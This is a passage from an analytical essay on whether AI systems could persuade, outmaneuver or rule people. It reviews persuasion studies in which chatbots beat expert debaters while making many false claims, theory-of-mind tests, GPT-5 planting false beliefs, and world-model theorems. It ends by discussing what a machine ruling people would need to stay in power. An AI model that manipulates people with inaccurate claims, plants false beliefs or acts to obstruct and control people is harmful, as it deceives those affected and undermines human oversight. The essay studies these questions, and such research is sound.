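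The instruction to use facts was one of eight strategies. Two others depend heavily on the listener. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about a person's experiences and listens without judging, and in moral reframing, the persuader fits the argument to the person's values. Both did worse than an instruction that said only "Be as persuasive as you can". The number of factual claims in a conversation mattered more. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

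Many of those claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a recent version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

### Why knowing the person adds so little

Personal information added less than a twentieth of the average effect, about the same as the difference associated with one or two extra claims. It hardly helped even in the version where the model received the person's initial rating and her written reasons for it before the conversation began.

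An invented example shows how this could happen. A woman opposes a new nuclear power station because she worries about the waste. A persuader who knows this can talk about waste straight away. A chatbot that doesn't know can make claims about cost, jobs, safety and waste until one of them answers her worry. If each claim has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of $n$ claims succeeds is

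$$1-0.9^n.$$

This is 27% with three claims, 72% with 12, and 93% with 25. Knowing her reason greatly helps someone who has time for three claims, but it makes little difference to a chatbot that can make 25.

The small effect is therefore evidence that a model can persuade people without information about them in advance, but weaker evidence that it has no picture of them at all. Everyone in the experiment could reply to the model, so a model without a participant's written explanation could still learn about that person's worry from the replies. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message did, perhaps because the model adapted to them or because it had room for more claims. A model might also be given a person's reasons and use them poorly.

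Other experiments disagree on whether personal information helps a machine persuade. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it knew its opponent's demographic details, but also large studies in which such details added little to a good general argument. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on appeals for donations. Appeals that fitted the recipient raised more money than general ones in only one experiment, but appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. A machine that guesses wrongly about a person can therefore be less persuasive than one that makes a general appeal.

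### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people who persuade for a living, who might be expected to make better use of what they know about their listeners. The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a program. The table shows how much opinions shifted on ten British policy questions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

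| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters did not close the gap with the AI, even though they chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching did not close it either, although it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

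The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Since the restriction didn't change what the model knew about people, its advantage over experts must have come mainly from how much and how quickly it could write.

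But the number of claims can't fully explain differences in persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. For a given number of claims, people may have been about 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. One possible explanation is that the debaters had a better sense of which claims would work on whom. But most human persuaders said they relied less on facts than on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening, and their conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

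The AI could also persuade people to donate money. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was now too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. The participants had also volunteered for a paid survey and were talking with strangers, so a friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive than the people in the experiment. Nobody had much at stake, as in the laboratory experiments on steering choices.

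### A game that requires questions

In these experiments, a model could succeed without learning anything about the person. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames, designed to rule this out. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target is missing four.

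Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target currently prefers proposal C. The target values safety, speed and trust. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe. If the persuader also reveals that a third proposal, B, would increase both speed and trust, the target will choose B. In every game, the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others, and the right selection depends on what the target knows and wants.

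The target is a simple program that always chooses the best proposal given its information. It answers questions honestly but never volunteers anything, and rhetoric doesn't affect it. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" version of the game, but has to ask in the "hidden" version.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, the persuader must reveal two, must not reveal two others, and can safely reveal the remaining five. If the persuader reveals $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

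$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right].$$

The term before the brackets is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the term in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. Their product is highest at six disclosures, where it is about 7.5%. The researchers set the chance level at a more generous 10%.

With 124 human persuaders, the target chose the right proposal in 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, won 78% of revealed games, but in hidden games it did significantly worse than people and not significantly better than chance. It could work out what to reveal once it knew what the target wanted, but it rarely asked. Its opening message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people.

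The human result isn't impressive either. Some people won all their games and others won none, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions. People also did no better when they could see all the information they needed. The game shows that some people can plan this way, but not that most people do.

### People are easier to persuade than the program

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a later reasoning model, and then replaced the program with human targets. In one experiment, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well. In another, they acted on their own values.

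| Target | Persuader | Wins, hidden | Wins, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 failed in the hidden game, as o1-preview had. Against people playing a role, it won about half of the hidden games while asking, on average, fewer than one question in every two games. It kept revealing a lot of information, the same approach that had failed against the program. Given the facts o3 revealed in those games, the program would have chosen o3's proposal only 2% of the time.

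People helped o3 in several ways. Some told it what they cared about without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its earlier choice, but a person could switch to the one o3 wanted. People who acted on their own values could also change their minds about what mattered. They weren't simply making mistakes, though, and in the role-playing games o3 got what it wanted without defeating anyone. Nobody's choice in those games served the assigned values worse than the program's choice would have, and 19% of choices served them better, because some proposals suited both sides.

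The numbers are also uncertain. The researchers dropped more than half of the games, mostly because targets' first choices didn't match their values, and the 94% comes from 18 games. o3's lead over human persuaders was significant only in the revealed games. The human persuaders' 34% against role-players is hard to call a success, because a person picking one of the three proposals at random would choose the persuader's a third of the time. But the gap between o3's 6% and 51% is large enough to support the main conclusion that a model can persuade cooperative people without first finding out what they know and want.

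Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 has learned which kinds of argument tend to work but lacks a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices. They acknowledge other explanations, such as poor multi-step planning or confusion about such an unhelpful partner. The revealed games are some evidence against their suggestion, because o3 did well there at working out how a new fact would change a target's choice.

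The program resembles an opponent more closely than the people did. Someone who distrusts a machine will keep her plans to herself and may lie when the machine asks about them, though the program never lied. o3's success with cooperative people is therefore poor evidence that it could defeat people who distrust it.

### Stating a belief and using it

MindGames tests whether a model acts on what another person believes. Older tests of theory of mind only check whether the test-taker can say what the person believes or will do. In the standard false-belief test, a child sees someone put an object somewhere and leave the room. Somebody else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave models 40 newly written tests of this kind, so that they couldn't have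 memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman then altered such tests slightly. In one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. It had apparently learned what usually follows in stories about mislabelled bags without connecting what a person sees with what she believes.

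*SimpleToM* (2024) found a different gap. The leading models of that year were much better at stating what someone knows than at predicting or judging that person's behaviour. Suppose a shopper takes a sealed carton of sour milk off the shelf. A model might correctly say that she doesn't know the milk is sour, then predict that she will complain to the staff instead of paying. Asked afterwards whether it was reasonable of her to pay, the model might say no.

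Small models still show this gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 100% at stating what people know, 69.6% at predicting their behaviour and 3.1% at judging whether that behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would give the right judgement about half the time, so the model almost always made the same mistake. Perhaps it judged people by what the reader knows.

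The gap matters because, to defeat someone's plan, a machine must correctly predict what she will do. If it can identify what a shopper believes but predicts that she will act on facts she doesn't have, it will be wrong about which counter she goes to.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's answers were consistent with each other. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed another with the same logical structure. Its predictions of what people would do also often disagreed with what it inferred about their minds. The two should agree if GPT-4o derives both from one model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

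### Do the failures shrink with newer models?

Defenders of language models can reply that these are failures of performance, meaning that the model has the ability but doesn't use it in a particular test. Similarly, an adult who understands false beliefs may forget, while explaining something, that her listener hasn't heard the background. On this view, models should fail less often as they improve or as researchers word their questions better.

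Newer models make fewer errors on tests that ask about beliefs. One experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how much a model's own knowledge distorts its estimate of where someone will look for an object. GPT-4o and its smaller version made frequent errors, but GPT-5 was almost perfect and showed no such distortion. Most of the recent failures come from older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and GPT-oss-20B, which is small enough to run on a home computer.

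Some evidence also suggests that models are getting better at using others' beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to plan a series of actions that will leave others with particular beliefs, true or false, without persuading them in conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than human participants did, although changes in context affected GPT-5 more than the humans. This ability is close to what a machine would need to mislead an opponent.

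MindGames is less encouraging for the defenders, because o3 was newer than o1-preview but did no better in the hidden game. However, o3 dates from April 2025, and Moore and colleagues didn't test any model from 2026. GPT-5 succeeded at planting beliefs, but that doesn't show whether it would ask a silent target the questions that o3 didn't ask.

The best evidence that o1-preview had the ability to win the hidden game but didn't use it comes from variations on the original study. Telling the model that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help. But when the researchers showed it an example of a well-played game, it won 60% of the time, and when they made it choose at every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80%. Each variation involved only 20 games, but these are large improvements for a model whose training hadn't changed. Weaker models asked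 more questions under the same conditions but didn't win more often, so they seem to have lacked the ability.

The reply is therefore well supported for tests with questions about beliefs, and partly supported for planning. But it offers little reassurance to anyone who hopes that a machine's poor understanding will protect them. Giving o1-preview a menu with two options was enough to make it ask its target what the target knew and wanted, and anyone who builds a persuasive chatbot can add such a menu.

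## Proofs that an adaptable agent needs a model of its surroundings

The people who talked with these chatbots had no particular reason to resist them. But someone who finds her plan obstructed will look for another, and she may think of one that nobody has tried. Past frequencies then become a poor guide to what she will do, and they tend to fail just when the machine acts on them, because the obstruction causes the change. This is the most serious objection to the argument that a machine can defeat human plans without understanding them. If it is right, such a machine would succeed only until people noticed what it was doing.

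### Lucas and Deutsch

The economist Robert Lucas raised a version of this objection in 1976. Forecasters fitted equations to past data, such as how much of their income households spend, and used these equations to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that the equations describe how people behave while they expect the old policy to continue. When a government changes its policy, people's expectations change, and the equations no longer hold.

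Suppose a government has occasionally given households a one-off tax rebate. Households spent 20 cents of each dollar and saved the rest because they didn't expect another rebate. A forecaster using these records would predict that a permanent tax cut of $100 a year will raise spending by about $20 a year. But households that expect the money every year may spend $90 of it. More records wouldn't have helped the forecaster, since they would all have been about one-off rebates.

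Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and expect, then work out how they would respond to a policy they had never experienced. This is a model of intentions, and it might represent households as wanting a steady standard of living without explaining why. His criticism therefore counts against forecasting from a table of frequencies, but it doesn't show that a forecaster has to know people's reasons for what they want.

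The physicist David Deutsch makes a more demanding claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can create new explanations, and that nobody can predict what knowledge they will create, because anyone who could predict it would already have it. A plan may depend on an idea no one has had yet. On this view, only a mind that can create explanations itself could keep up with people, and Deutsch would count such a mind as a person.

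But if new knowledge is unpredictable, no opponent could foresee people's discoveries, not even one that creates explanations, though such an opponent might work out what a new plan was for as soon as it saw signs of one. New ideas also help people only where they have room to use them. The poker players who faced Pluribus had very little, but people outside games have far more.

### The good regulator theorem

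Conant and Ashby (1970) made an early attempt at a proof about agents in general, which neither Lucas nor Deutsch offered. Their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It considered a regulator that responds to events in a system to keep the outcome steady, such as a control tower dealing with air traffic. People often cite the title as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Conant and Ashby themselves concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

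What they proved is narrower. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $R$ the regulator's response, and $Z$ the outcome, which $S$ and $R$ together determine. The regulator sees $S$ and responds with some probability for each possible response. Conant and Ashby call it successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that the simplest successful regulator never chooses at random, so each state of the system leads to one fixed response.

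For example, suppose a prisoner tries the door, the window and a tunnel equally often. A guard sees which one she is trying and can stop her by standing there. He always stops her at the window and the tunnel, but when she tries the door, he tosses a coin to decide between the door and the window. She then escapes one time in six, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If he always went to the door when she tried it, she would never escape, and the entropy would be zero. The figures match those of an abstract example in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on LessWrong.

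The general proof works the same way. Suppose that in some state, a regulator's random choice leads sometimes to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could slightly favor the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. The outcomes would then be less evenly spread, which always lowers the entropy, so the original regulator wasn't the best. A successful regulator can still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but that randomness doesn't lower the entropy, and removing it leaves one response for each state.

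Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system because it maps the system's states to the regulator's responses. But suppose the guard can also lock the whole cell block, and does so every night without looking at the prisoner. He is a perfect regulator because the outcome never varies and he never chooses at random. His rule therefore counts as a model, although it contains no information about her. A guard who let her out every night would also qualify, because low entropy only requires the outcome to be predictable.

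Conant and Ashby acknowledge that more complicated regulators can be just as successful without being models. They also assume that the frequencies of events in the system stay roughly constant, or change slowly enough for the regulator's rule to change with them. A prisoner who invents a new escape route breaks that assumption. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth writes that he may never have seen a mathematics paper with a more misleading title and summary than Conant and Ashby's.

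In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that does cover every good regulator, but they change what counts as a model. They choose a set of acceptable situations and call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment never leave that set. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates consistently as its sensors receive new information. The guard who locks everything can also have a belief in this sense, but it never gets more specific than "she may be trying any of the three routes". Virgo and colleagues accept such trivial models and stress that the observer attributes the beliefs to the agent. Every good regulator therefore has a model in their sense, but some of these models would not help the agent predict anyone.

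### Adapting to changed surroundings

The guard's rule passes as a model because he has to succeed in only one prison. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, obtained a stronger result by requiring an agent to do well under many changes to its surroundings. Their agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing part of its surroundings, and receives a score. They imagine changing the surroundings and telling the agent what has changed, but not letting it practise. For example, they might fix a variable at some value, or make one change with probability 30% and another with 70%.

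The agent's regret is the difference between the best possible average score and its own. Richens and Everitt prove that if its regret is small under all such changes, an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score can be calculated from its decisions. They assume that:

- the agent's decision affects its score but not its surroundings,
- the best decision depends on how likely the various states of the surroundings are,
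- whoever does the calculation knows how the score depends on the decision and the surroundings.

The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the score varies but not its average.

Suppose an agent forecasts whether the workers at a factory will stay at home tomorrow, and gets a point if it is right. Records show that walkouts often follow union votes, but votes might cause walkouts, or discontent might cause both. A researcher tells the agent that, with probability $q$, someone will force the union to hold a vote, and that otherwise a court order will make everyone come to work. If $p$ is the chance of a walkout after a forced vote, the overall chance of a walkout is $qp$. The agent should start forecasting a walkout once this exceeds one half, so the switch happens at

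$$q=\frac{1}{2p}.$$

If a perfect agent switches at $q = 0.714$, then $p$ must be 0.7. The researcher can repeat the test with a ban on votes instead of a forced vote. If the chance of a walkout is lower under the ban, votes cause walkouts. If $p$ is below one half, the agent never switches, so the researcher replaces the court order with a lockout that keeps everyone at home. The agent may not store 0.7 itself, but it couldn't switch at the right point without equivalent information.

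An imperfect agent that loses up to 0.05 points on average may switch too early or too late, anywhere between about $q = 0.68$ and $q = 0.75$, so the researcher's estimate of $p$ will be between 0.67 and 0.74. In general, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model is at most roughly proportional to it, although weak causal links may be missing. The full proof repeats such tests for every variable that influences the score, including those the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret after any of these changes.

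This supports a more general form of Lucas's point. An agent can't adapt to all these changes if its training data fit several causal explanations equally well, however much of that data it has. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge their risks without experimenting on them, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms. A medical AI that judged the risks as well as she did would need the same knowledge.

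Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a causal model. Their theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its surroundings, but a person does respond when a machine obstructs their plan. They expect that the proof can be extended to such cases, because the assumption mainly serves to simplify it.

### Goals with several steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The surroundings always work the same way, but the goals vary. There are finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals may have several steps and offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine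 in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to consider how likely each option is to succeed.

Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success on each is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a particular action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues give a method for calculating an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's behaviour, with an error of at most

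$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The table shows what this means for an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.1$).

| True probability | Steps in the longest goals | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 1,001 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.005 |

An agent that can pursue long enough goals must contain an accurate model, even if it usually fails to reach them. With $\delta = 0.9$ and goals of 10,001 steps, the possible error for a probability of 0.3 is still only about 0.02. But the agent may know very little about rare events. In the last row of the table, the possible error is almost five times the probability. This matters for predicting people, because a plan that has hardly ever been tried is a rare event.

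The proof relies on the agent's choice between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30% of the time. For ten presses, it can aim for the door to open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The door opens at most twice with probability 38% and at most three times with probability 65%, so a perfect robot chooses "more than two" when $r$ is 2 but "at most three" when $r$ is 3. Its actions reveal which goal it chose. A perfect robot would switch goals between these two values of $r$ only if the true probability of the door opening were between about 26% and 35%. With 100 presses, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

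Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on goals for the next step doesn't narrow down the probability that a given action will have a given result. Suppose one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A robot that wants the door open now will pull the better lever, but it would pull the same one if the figures were 51% and 49%, so its choice doesn't reveal either figure. Shannon's penny-matching machine also looked only one step ahead, so its success doesn't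 imply that it had a model of this kind.

### What the proofs leave open

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The theorems don't show that the machine consults a picture of the world before it acts, which some people may think understanding requires. But a machine that met the theorems' conditions would have more than a table of frequencies, wherever it kept the extra information.

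The extra information may have nothing to do with reasons. In the factory example, the agent needs the chance of a walkout with and without a vote, and it can have both figures without representing anything the workers want. It needs more information if their reasons can change too. Suppose they are striking over pay, and the company offers them a rise. Pay is then one of the variables that affect the score, so an agent with low regret must contain information about how a rise would affect a strike. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under changes to every such variable. If these include working hours, the risk that the factory will close and how managers treat the staff, the agent must have learned how workers respond to all of them. Learning this is a large part of knowing what workers count for or against a strike. The theorem therefore requires more understanding of people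 when more of the things they care about can change.

Neither theorem deals with a plan that depends on a new idea. Richens and Everitt exclude changes that add new variables to the surroundings, and Richens and colleagues assume a fixed list of states and actions. Deutsch's unforeseeable discoveries would add to both the variables and the list. The theorem about goals also requires an agent that can see the complete state of its surroundings, and people's thoughts are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of that state.

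The theorems also don't cover a machine that has to win only once, or in only one setting. For example, the Go program that used the cyclic attack needed to beat only KataGo. The theorem about goals assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, but a machine that people will switch off after its first failed attempt can't do that.

Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have needed models because failure can mean death, so they had to solve new tasks without practice. The same would be true of a machine that had to be ready for whatever its first attempt required. But a machine that made only one attempt could win without a model if it had the right move by luck or because a person had worked it out beforehand. The proofs can't rule out a single victory of that kind, but they make it much harder to believe that such a machine would keep winning as people changed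 their tactics.

### Predicting someone from what she has done

If a machine does need to know how people will act in new circumstances, it could try to learn this by watching them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer could learn this way, although they had in mind people watching an AI. They assume that the AI chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's decisions in the surroundings where it was observed. They also assume that the observers know what the AI is trying to maximise and have complete records of its decisions and their results.

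In one of their examples, an AI chooses between two treatments. Two fifths of patients have a certain blood pressure, and among them treatment B works for everyone and treatment A for half. Another drug then gives every patient that blood pressure. The other three fifths never had it before, so the records contain no evidence of how well the AI expects the treatments to work for them. It may believe that A would now help all of them and B none, or the reverse. Its estimate of B's overall advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observers can't tell which treatment it will choose.

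They can tell if the new circumstances were common enough in the records. Suppose that a share $p$ of patients already had the blood pressure in question, whichever treatment they received, and that B's success rate among them was higher by $g$. The observers can be sure that the AI will prefer B to A if

$$pg>1-p.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $g = 0.5$, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2, so the observers can rule out treatment A. If $p$ is one half or less, they can't rule out either treatment, because $g$ can't be greater than 1. Watching the AI in several settings can narrow the possibilities. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not what, the observers can't rule out any decision.

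The mathematics would be the same if a machine were observing a person instead of an AI, but the task would be harder. People don't always choose what they think best, and the machine has no complete statement of what they want. If the road closes, a commuter who has driven to work every day for ten years might take the train, cycle or work at home, and her past driving is consistent with all three.

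Bellot and colleagues show that observation alone often can't reveal what someone will do in new circumstances, but a machine needn't rely only on the commuter's past behaviour. It can ask her, read what she has written, or find out what other commuters did when their road closed. It can also experiment, as the subscription program did when it obstructed customers at random. People predict each other in new situations partly by assuming that others are like themselves, and a machine that has learned from enough human writing may be able to use the same assumption. A machine can also sometimes defeat her plan without predicting what she will do, just as a guard who locks the whole cell block doesn't have to work out which route the prisoner will try.

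### Can a machine model people well enough to rule them?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no machine could ever have an adequate model of people. Their target is artificial general intelligence, a single system at least as capable as a person across most kinds of task. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in detail. In outline, it runs:

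1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its cognitive functions in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
5. So a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible, and so is one that could rule people.

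Landgrebe and Smith give two reasons for the fourth step. The behaviour of a complex system depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averages over many cases or long periods leave out information that matters. They apply this to conversation, which they think has no stable distribution that could supply adequate training data. People converse because they share background knowledge and can interpret each other in light of their intentions at the time. If machines can't do this, they will fail as soon as people do something new. This is the most general form of the objection from adaptation.

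Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, replies that they have shown at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any "known" type of model, but don't prove that nobody could invent another type. He adds that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively, which makes the fourth step true almost by definition. The complex-systems specialists they cite disagree and describe such systems as algorithmic.

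He also rejects the second step. Many AI researchers want a program that produces the results of human thinking, not one that copies the process in the brain. He also doubts that a machine needs exact predictions. Landgrebe and Smith demand a level of reliability from self-driving cars that only a mathematical proof could provide. But people drive without it, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be an improvement. People also hold conversations without being able to predict how they will go.

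This last reply matters most for defeating plans, because a machine that obstructs people has to predict them better than they can adapt to it, and that may take far less than perfect prediction. The chatbots that out-persuaded expert debaters are also evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism about language, since nobody could have predicted exactly how those conversations would go. The chatbots didn't need to master every aspect of language to do this, and their success doesn't show that they had.

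Landgrebe and Smith's doubts apply more strongly to a machine that has to rule people for a long time. If such a machine had to make one important decision a month and got 99% of them right, its chance of going ten years without a mistake would be about 30%. Meanwhile, the people it ruled would keep looking for new ways around it. To stay in power, it would have to recover from its mistakes, as human governments do, and correct its model of people before they could exploit its next mistake.
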